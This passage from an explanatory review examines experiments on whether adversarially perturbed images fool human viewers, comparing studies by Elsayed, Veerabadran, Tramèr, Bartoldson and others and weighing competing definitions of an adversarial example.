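The model's predictions are close to three of the four results, although the two results with three other labels involve only ten patterns. The model predicts less agreement than people showed when choosing among 48 labels, so they must have noticed something more specific in at least some patterns, as they surely did with the chain-link fence.

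The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five patterns for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which looked most and least like the category. New participants then chose among four labels for these patterns. They agreed with the network well above chance on the most typical patterns and significantly below chance on the least typical ones, although the network was equally confident about both. Selecting patterns this way made some difference between the two sets almost inevitable, but the result still shows that a network's confidence is a poor guide to whether a pattern contains anything people can use to identify the category.

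In two other experiments, agreement fell to about chance without such selection. When people chose among ten labels, they agreed with the machine on 26 per cent of patterns made to fool networks trained on photographs, but on barely more than the 10 per cent expected by chance for patterns made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues also used gradients to make their own static images. People were asked which of three such images contained a given object, and they did no better than chance on any of them.

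The last experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When people chose between the networks' label and competing ones, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. A network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time, while two networks agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. But the researchers had asked 20 other people what the patterns looked like and used their answers as a guide to the competing labels, so participants could be expected to prefer those labels.

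Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. Their results are good evidence that most of these patterns lack features that identify the category for a person. People would call a clear photograph of a volcano a volcano whatever the other labels were. But the patterns are a poor basis for a conclusion about objects in general because, as Reznik and colleagues point out, classifiers learn to tell classes of object apart, not to distinguish objects from arbitrary non-objects. Training does not prepare a network for an image such as an orange curve, which it may label a volcano.

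### Lawns and omelettes

Nearly all of these images were synthetic patterns or had conspicuous changes, so neither the agreement nor the criticism applies directly to faint perturbations of photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda image, even in a forced choice. They thought the limits of eyesight might explain this, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation for disagreements between people and networks in general, because networks also fail on changes that people see easily, such as an object in an unusual pose.

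Veerabadran and colleagues used small perturbations partly because of this problem. They argue that with the earlier, more obvious changes, a participant could make an educated guess about how somebody else would answer. Participants have much less to base a guess on when neither copy of an omelette photograph differs from the original by more than two steps in any colour value. Yet the effect at that limit was so small that educated guesses on a few trials could produce it. If people correctly followed a cue on one trial in 25 and chose at random on the rest, they would make the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time, as they did in the experiment.

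For their brief cat-or-dog task, Elsayed and colleagues removed photographs with large green lawns or fields because almost all of them showed dogs. If these had stayed in, someone who glimpsed only a patch of green could have answered "dog" and usually been right.

Although the test pictures had no lawns, the networks had learned from ImageNet pictures that did, so a perturbation towards "dog" might add some green to the background. At ε = 32, it could raise every green value by an eighth of the full range. The flipped control rules out an even green tint as the reason people made more errors with the unflipped perturbation, because such a tint looks the same upside down. It does not rule out a greener patch of ground under the animal, which flipping would move to the top of the picture.

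Pictures where both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane pushed towards "dog", had no flipped control, so even a uniform tint could have contributed to that result. Flipped perturbations almost never changed networks' answers, so a tint is unlikely to have been the main way the attack worked on them. But it might still influence a person who has 63 milliseconds to look and no correct answer to give.

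In the paired comparisons, any cue must come from the perturbations, but participants can choose their own strategy. Veerabadran and colleagues call the question of which of two omelettes looks more like a cat "seemingly nonsensical." One participant might look for a hint of ears, another pick the copy with softer contours, and a third try to predict the machine's choice.

Asking opposite questions about the same pair rules out a fixed preference for one copy, and people's choices did not follow visible distortion. But neither control rules out a cue that people use differently depending on the question. A participant could pick the softer copy when looking for a cat and the harder-edged one when looking for a truck. Softness is not specific to cats, so this would be a superficial cue, much like the orange curve. Participants must still have picked up something from the pictures, even if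 they then reasoned about it, because the question doesn't indicate which copy the researchers pushed towards "cat".

The volcano experiment suggests a harder version of the task. A truck is an easy alternative to a cat, much like a random label, while a fox or a rabbit would be closer to a competing label. Much of the effect could disappear in this version, since Elsayed's early comparison of copies pushed toward cat with copies pushed toward dog gave an unreliable result. But that might also happen because similar targets produce perturbations that differ less.

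### Asking without suggesting an answer

Letting participants in the brief task type whatever they thought they had seen would remove the help that labels give. An increase in "dog" answers to perturbed cats would then be stronger evidence of dog features than the same increase with two buttons. Answers such as "fox" or "blurry animal" would also be informative, because, as Veerabadran and colleagues note, a forced choice cannot reveal whether people see some third class. If they do, the picture may have become a less convincing cat without becoming a dog.

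For the paired task, asking participants to describe the pictures would be more useful than asking them to name them, since everyone would still call both pictures omelettes. Participants could describe how the two copies differ before they learn which category to look for. Mentions of ears or fur would suggest semantic features, while words like "greener" or "softer" would suggest superficial cues. A second group could then try to guess the target class from the descriptions alone, to test whether the differences people can put into words are enough to identify it.

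A failure to name or describe anything would be hard to interpret, because people often perceive more than they can report. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, demonstrated this with garbled recordings that a speech-recognition program could transcribe but people reportedly heard as noise. When people could play each recording once, they transcribed 0.6 per cent correctly. Yet in two-way choices, where guessing would give 50 per cent, they did much better:

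| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Tell a recording from the same recording played backwards | 70.6% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

These results show that a forced choice can reveal knowledge that a free report misses. They don't show that people can detect a hidden cat in an image of an omelette, because the recordings were made from real phrases and had no clearer message competing with the hidden one.

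Lepori and Firestone also checked for educated guesses while keeping the forced choice. Someone who hears only "minus" should favour the smaller of two possible answers, since more subtractions lead to it. The researchers therefore looked separately at problems where this strategy gives the wrong answer, such as "9 minus 0" with a choice of 9 or 4. People were still right 67.8 per cent of the time, so they must have heard more than the operation. A similar test with pictures could push a photograph towards "dog" while making it less green. People who relied on green as a sign of a dog would then choose the wrong answer.

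Confidence ratings could also help. Reznik and colleagues had participants mark each choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". If people in the paired task still favoured the predicted copy when they said they were guessing, they would be less likely to be using a deliberate strategy, though they could still be responding to a cue they hadn't noticed.

No published study appears to have had people name or describe subtly perturbed photographs in their own words. Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" but gave people 48 possible answers. Dujmović and colleagues had 20 people supply their own labels, but for synthetic patterns, and used the labels only to help choose competing answers. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed photographs. The low error rate shows that the original class remained obvious, but not what else, if anything, people saw in the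 picture.

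## Whether these results show adversarial vulnerability in humans

Researchers largely agree about what participants did in these experiments but disagree about whether the perturbations fooled anyone. This is partly because they define adversarial examples differently and partly because an altered photograph has no obvious correct label. For example, a participant who presses "dog" for a perturbed photograph of a cat has made a mistake only if the picture still shows a cat.

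### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Most research on attacks instead tests whether a small change to the input alters the answer, which is easier to measure. Elsayed and colleagues say a common misunderstanding is that an adversarial example must alter a machine's answer but not a person's.

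Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, express the difference between a mistake and an altered answer with the help of a "labeling oracle", an imaginary judge who knows the true label of every picture. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer to an image x, O(x) the oracle's answer, and x* the altered image:

mistake: f(x*) ≠ O(x*)

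altered answer: f(x*) ≠ f(x), where x* differs from x by no more than ε

We can test whether a classifier's answer changed by running it on the original image x and the altered image x*, without an oracle O to give the true labels. If the first answer was correct, a changed answer is certain to be a mistake only if the true label stayed the same, that is, if O(x*) = O(x). Researchers usually assume this without checking.

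Elsayed and colleagues reject defining adversarial examples by disagreement with people, for two reasons. First, this would make adversarial examples for humans impossible, because a perturbation would have to change people's answers and also leave them unchanged. Second, human judgment is the wrong standard for some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, where arithmetic determines the answer and people in a hurry are probably not very good at finding it. They also don't require a perturbation to be imperceptible, because a change in how someone classifies a picture is already a change in what that person perceives.

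It is hard to say what a perturbed photograph really shows, because it probably no longer matches any real scene and there is no equivalent of arithmetic for checking the answer. Elsayed and colleagues assume that its true class is the one people gave the original photograph, and that their perturbations are too small to change that class.

Both definitions must be adjusted to apply to people. A person may answer differently each time they see the same picture, so researchers can only compare how often people give each answer. If errors rise from 20 to 26 per 100 trials, the perturbation must have changed at least six answers, but researchers can't tell which ones. The participant's answer at that moment also can't serve as the oracle, or the participant could never be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues showed participants a picture for 63 milliseconds and used people with unlimited time as the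 oracle.

### Real evidence and wrong answers

The main objection to saying that the perturbations fooled people is that they changed what the pictures show. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A perturbation towards "dog" adds real features of a dog.
2. Someone who responds to real features makes no mistake.
3. An adversarial example must cause a mistake.
4. Therefore these pictures are not adversarial examples for people.

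There is good evidence that perturbations from robust networks add real features, but much less evidence that perturbations from standard networks do. Even if every perturbation adds such features, the objection has a weakness, because real features can still lead people to a wrong answer.

Suppose that in a brief glimpse a viewer notices a hint of a long muzzle in 60 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs. If cats and dogs are equally common, three out of four pictures with the hint show a dog, so it is sensible to answer "dog" whenever the hint appears. If an attacker then shades a hint of a muzzle into every cat, a viewer who follows the same rule will get every cat wrong.

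A "mistake" can mean a wrong answer or a fault in how someone reached it. If people and networks share a flaw, people who respond to the perturbation make both kinds of mistake. If the perturbation adds dog features, a viewer can process the picture correctly and still give the wrong answer. Elsayed and colleagues use a definition that concerns only the answer, so a perturbation can fool people whichever explanation is right.

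The objection that people are not fooled when they respond to real features applies equally to networks. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks respond to patterns that help them recognise real photographs, yet it still counts as a mistake when a network labels a barely altered photo of a cat "dog".

The objection is partly right, because adding enough dog features to an image eventually makes it a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues reply that their perturbations were too small to do this. People with no time limit generally still name the original class, so the researchers are confident that they fooled the hurried viewers without changing the pictures' true class.

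This is a good reply for the brief cat-or-dog task, although that study's evidence about unhurried viewers is informal. In the later version without a time limit, about six in seven answers were still correct, but perturbed pictures produced more errors than the flipped control. If the majority decides what a picture shows, those extra errors are mistakes too, and people made them without being hurried. However, the average could hide a few pictures that most people called dogs, like the dog-like cat that Elsayed and colleagues left out of their experiment. The objection would succeed for those pictures.

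Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge a further limit to this reply. If the judgments of people with unlimited time define the correct label, no experiment can show that a perturbation fools such people in general. Showing that would require a better source of truth than human labels.

The correct label for an altered photograph could be judged by its origin, so that a photograph taken of a cat counts as a cat. Buckner compares adversarial images with the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. People demanded to know the dress's real colour, but he argues that this question has no clear answer for artificially generated versions of the image. He says the same of most adversarial images, which are created only to make people and networks disagree. A perturbed photograph of a cat still starts with a real cat, so its origin is a sensible guide to the correct label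 while the changes are slight. Origin becomes a poor guide as the changes grow. If an artist paints a dog over the photograph, viewers who say "dog" are right.

### Choices with no right answer

In many of the experiments, participants had no correct answer to choose. Elsayed and colleagues describe the trials in which people saw an aeroplane and had to choose "cat" or "dog" as forcing participants to make a mistake. But participants would have been wrong even if the aeroplane had been unaltered, because neither option was correct. The perturbation only affected which wrong answer they chose. This effect is a bias, meaning a systematic shift in choices that need not reduce accuracy.

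The paired comparisons also show a bias. Participants who saw two copies of an omelette had to say which looked more like a cat. Choosing the copy pushed towards "cat" was correct if the perturbation had added a trace of a cat. If it had exploited a flaw in vision, the choice was still not a mistake, because the question was about appearance and that copy may still have looked more cat-like to them. The network that chose the predicted copy far more often than people did was more sensitive to the perturbation, but its choices were no more mistaken for the same reasons.

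A question about what the pictures contain, such as which copy has more evidence of a cat, could have a wrong answer. But to score the answers, researchers would need to know what the perturbation contains, which is what is in dispute.

The best-controlled experiments, with perturbation limits from 2 to 16, provide evidence that the perturbations bias people's choices. The evidence that they cause mistakes comes from the cat-or-dog tasks and similar tasks with other pairs of classes, where the limit was 32. A small bias could also cause mistakes at lower limits, in pictures that people find almost equally likely to show a cat or a dog. Ordinary photographs usually show the original class far too clearly for a small bias to change people's answers.

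### Pictures that people relabel

Some perturbations make most viewers name a different class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports a possible example from an informal lecture demonstration by Stanislav Fort. He showed two pictures attacked at ε = 8, and the audience agreed with the classifier's new answers, "road" instead of "house" and "mountain" instead of "sea".

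The audience chose from a short list, so some people may have picked "road" only because the other options fit even less well. The pictures were within the stated limit, unlike those in an earlier attack on this type of classifier, where Fort found that a programming error had let the changes build up over successive rounds, to as much as 160. He suggests that some attacks within the limit change features that both people and networks use, so the network's new answer may not be a failure.

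In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a robust network at ε = 8 on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, and it misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled each misclassified picture, choosing from the ten classes and rating their confidence as high or low.

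The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did with high confidence. They called the remaining 727 pictures invalid. In 39 per cent of those (about 280), most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. The researchers call these pictures deceptive and say they clearly depict an object of another class. They describe the rest as ambiguous, with no clear object.

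The three people gave the original label to about 64 per cent of the altered pictures they judged. This figure is inferred from the 90.46 per cent they would have averaged over the whole test set if they had recognised every picture that the network got right. Their accuracy was on average 25 per cent lower than on the unaltered versions of the same pictures. Practice could explain part of that difference, since they labelled the altered versions first. The three were also members of the research team, who are a poor substitute for the general public, and the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The study still provides much better evidence than a lecture demonstration does that attacks at ε = 8 can change what people say a small picture shows.

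Bartoldson and colleagues write that the attacks transfer to people, "showing brittleness in human visual perception", but they also call the pictures invalid because the original labels no longer fit. These interpretations are hard to reconcile, because if a label no longer fits, people who reject it are right and their answers are not evidence of brittleness. When scoring networks, the researchers adopt the second interpretation and exclude the invalid pictures, which raises their own network's accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

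The ambiguous pictures are a separate case, because the oracle in the definitions by Tramèr and colleagues can also give a picture no label. All ten answers are then wrong, much as "cat" and "dog" are both wrong for an aeroplane. The attack has destroyed information about the original class without making the picture show another class.

Tramèr and colleagues also created the opposite of an ordinary attack, a change that alters a picture's true class while the network's answer stays the same. They used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. For each digit, they searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a digit's class as changed when at least 70 per cent of people agreed on a new digit.

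| How the researchers altered the digits | Altered digits with a new class |
|---|---|
| By computer, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels | 55% |
| By computer, each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range (ε ≈ 77) | 21% |
| By computer, each pixel by up to 0.4 of the range (ε = 102) | 37% |
| By hand, each pixel by up to 0.4 of the range | 88% |

The pictures with the 0.4 limit were tested on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87 per cent of the test digits, no change within that limit could alter its correct answer. The network kept the original label for 96 per cent of the computer-altered digits, but its labels matched people's for only about 60 per cent. For the digits altered by hand, the match fell to 12 per cent. The guarantee held, but the network was wrong because it kept its original answer after the digit had changed.

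If a 3 is redrawn as a 5, people who read it as a 5 are right, whether or not a network also switches to "5". So when an attack changes the answers of both people and a network, as in the lecture and the deceptive pictures, their agreement can't show that the attack fooled the people, because it may have changed what the picture depicts.

These limits are far larger than 8, and digits are much simpler than photographs, but the size of a change is an unreliable guide to whether a photograph has kept its class, too. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a total change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random change of the same size is imperceptible. They also prove that no simple measure of distance is likely to solve this problem. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could use it to classify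 a new picture perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A perturbation limit alone cannot guarantee that a picture has kept its class, so someone has to look at the picture to check.

The table sorts the cases according to whether people made a mistake, showed a bias or responded correctly to a changed image.

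| What people see and do | What the right answer is | Description |
|---|---|---|
| They glimpse a perturbed cat and press "dog" | "Cat", according to unhurried viewers | Mistake |
| They see an aeroplane pushed towards "dog" and choose "dog" over "cat" | Neither answer is right | Bias |
| They pick the cat-pushed copy of an omelette as more cat-like | The copy that looks more cat-like to them | Bias |
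| They read a redrawn 3 as a 5 | "5", because people agree on it | Correct response to a changed image |
| They call a deceptive picture by its new class | The new class if viewers decide, the original if the picture's origin does | Correct response or mistake |

### Bugs in vision or artifacts of it

Gaziv and colleagues interpret results like those in the last row as a weakness in people. Before describing their experiment, they argue that small targeted perturbations still dramatically change robust networks' answers, so if these networks have become as sensitive as people, then people must have massive undetected "bugs" in their visual processing. The experiment showed that the difference in sensitivity between networks and people had become much smaller but had not disappeared.

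Gaziv and colleagues count any answer that departs from the starting photograph's class as an "error", and the quotation marks are theirs. They had expected people's answers to be stable in this range because random changes of the same size barely affect people, and because two photographs typically differ by more than four times as much. But this reasoning works only if the distance between pictures is a good guide to their class, and the goldfinch example shows that it can be a very bad one. If Tramèr and colleagues scaled pixel values in the same way, the total change of 30 that Gaziv and colleagues allowed would be more than enough to insert the pineapple.

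Elsayed and colleagues' claim to have fooled people depends on viewers recovering the original class when they have more time. That defence doesn't work for Gaziv and colleagues' results either, because longer displays of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference to the effect. Judged by what viewers see, many of these perturbations simply changed the pictures. Surprisingly small changes were enough to turn a picture of a dog into one that people call a frog. This may be a property of pictures as much as a defect in the people who look at them.

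The objection about real features overlooks the possibility of what Buckner calls useful artifacts, such as lens flares. Human vision can produce such artifacts too. His example is a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the visual field. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably brought on an aura during his bicycle rides, and he had no visual migraines anywhere else. The aura was therefore a perfect sign that he had been cycling through that forest, although it was not a feature of the forest.

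An artifact like this can inform people, and it misleads only those who misinterpret it, as when a film viewer takes a lens flare for a beam from a weapon. Buckner writes mainly about networks and does not claim that artifacts explain people's choices in these experiments. But human vision could have a response that dogs usually trigger and that a perturbation can trigger without adding any part of a dog. A person who relied on that response would often be right about ordinary photographs and sometimes wrong about perturbed ones. Someone who felt that one omelette image looked slightly more dog-like would not be deceived unless they concluded that it showed a dog.

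### Weaknesses that belong to one brain

The human experiments all used perturbations computed on artificial neural networks, so they may have missed the most serious weaknesses in human vision. Kriegeskorte (2015) raised the possibility of such weaknesses in a review of neural networks as models of the brain, three years before the first of these experiments. The usual attack requires full knowledge of the target network's connections, and no method of studying the brain provides anything comparable. A brain might therefore have adversarial examples that nobody can compute. These might also be specific to that brain, so that a picture designed to fool one person would have no effect on another.

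Kriegeskorte argues that some weakness of this kind is probably inevitable, because any system that learns from a limited number of examples has to rely on assumptions to interpret other images, and those assumptions will be wrong for some of them. He doesn't regard this as a failure of human vision, which has to work under natural conditions, not against an attacker who knows every neural connection and can hold an image perfectly still on the retina.

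The study by Reznik and colleagues illustrates how much an indirect attack can miss. On images designed to make other pairs of networks disagree, their four robust networks matched people's choices between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent of the time. On images that targeted the network itself, the figure dropped to about 50 per cent, although part of the drop comes from how the researchers constructed the images. Still, testing a network only on images aimed at others would have overstated how closely it matches people. People have only ever taken this easier kind of test, with images aimed at something other than themselves, so Reznik and colleagues say their study cannot show whether individual observers have similar weaknesses.

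A weakness specific to one person's visual system would also be hard to detect in experiments that pool many people's answers. Suppose a picture of a cat is designed to exploit one person's weakness, and raises that person's rate of "dog" answers from 5 to 95 per cent. If nine other people see the same picture and stay at 5 per cent, the group's average rises only to 14 per cent. Perturbations that were not designed for a particular person would probably not reveal the weakness at all.

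Guo and colleagues came closest to a direct attack by computing image perturbations tailored to neurons they recorded in one macaque, but they did not test whether the monkey mistook one object for another.

A flaw shared by all people is much harder to demonstrate than one found in a single person, because everyone who might supply the correct label has the flaw too. If one person with plenty of time insisted that a picture showed a dog and everyone else saw a cat, the others could supply the correct label, and the objection that the picture itself had changed would not apply.

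### A verdict for each definition

If an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, the brief cat-or-dog task shows that people are vulnerable. The perturbations made hurried viewers give more answers that unhurried viewers would reject, which counts as fooling them even if the perturbations worked by adding real dog features. The perturbations were visible and caused only a few extra errors per hundred answers. The version without a time limit suggests that they can also mislead a minority of unhurried viewers. The paired comparisons with smaller perturbations do not show vulnerability in this sense, because the questions had no wrong answer. Pictures that most unhurried people relabel do not show it either, unless a picture's correct label depends on its origin.

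If adversarial vulnerability means only that a small change to an image can alter the answer, people are clearly vulnerable, especially to perturbations from robust networks. But this conclusion is weak, because an observer who never made a mistake would also count as vulnerable. That observer would change their answer from "3" to "5" if someone redrew the 3 as a 5.

If an adversarial change is defined as one that alters a machine's answer but not a person's, no experiment could show that people are vulnerable. Even so, the human results make this definition harder to apply. At ε = 2, almost everyone would still call a perturbed picture of an omelette an omelette, so the picture counts as adversarial if a person's "answer" is the name they give it, but it may not if their answers also include which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.
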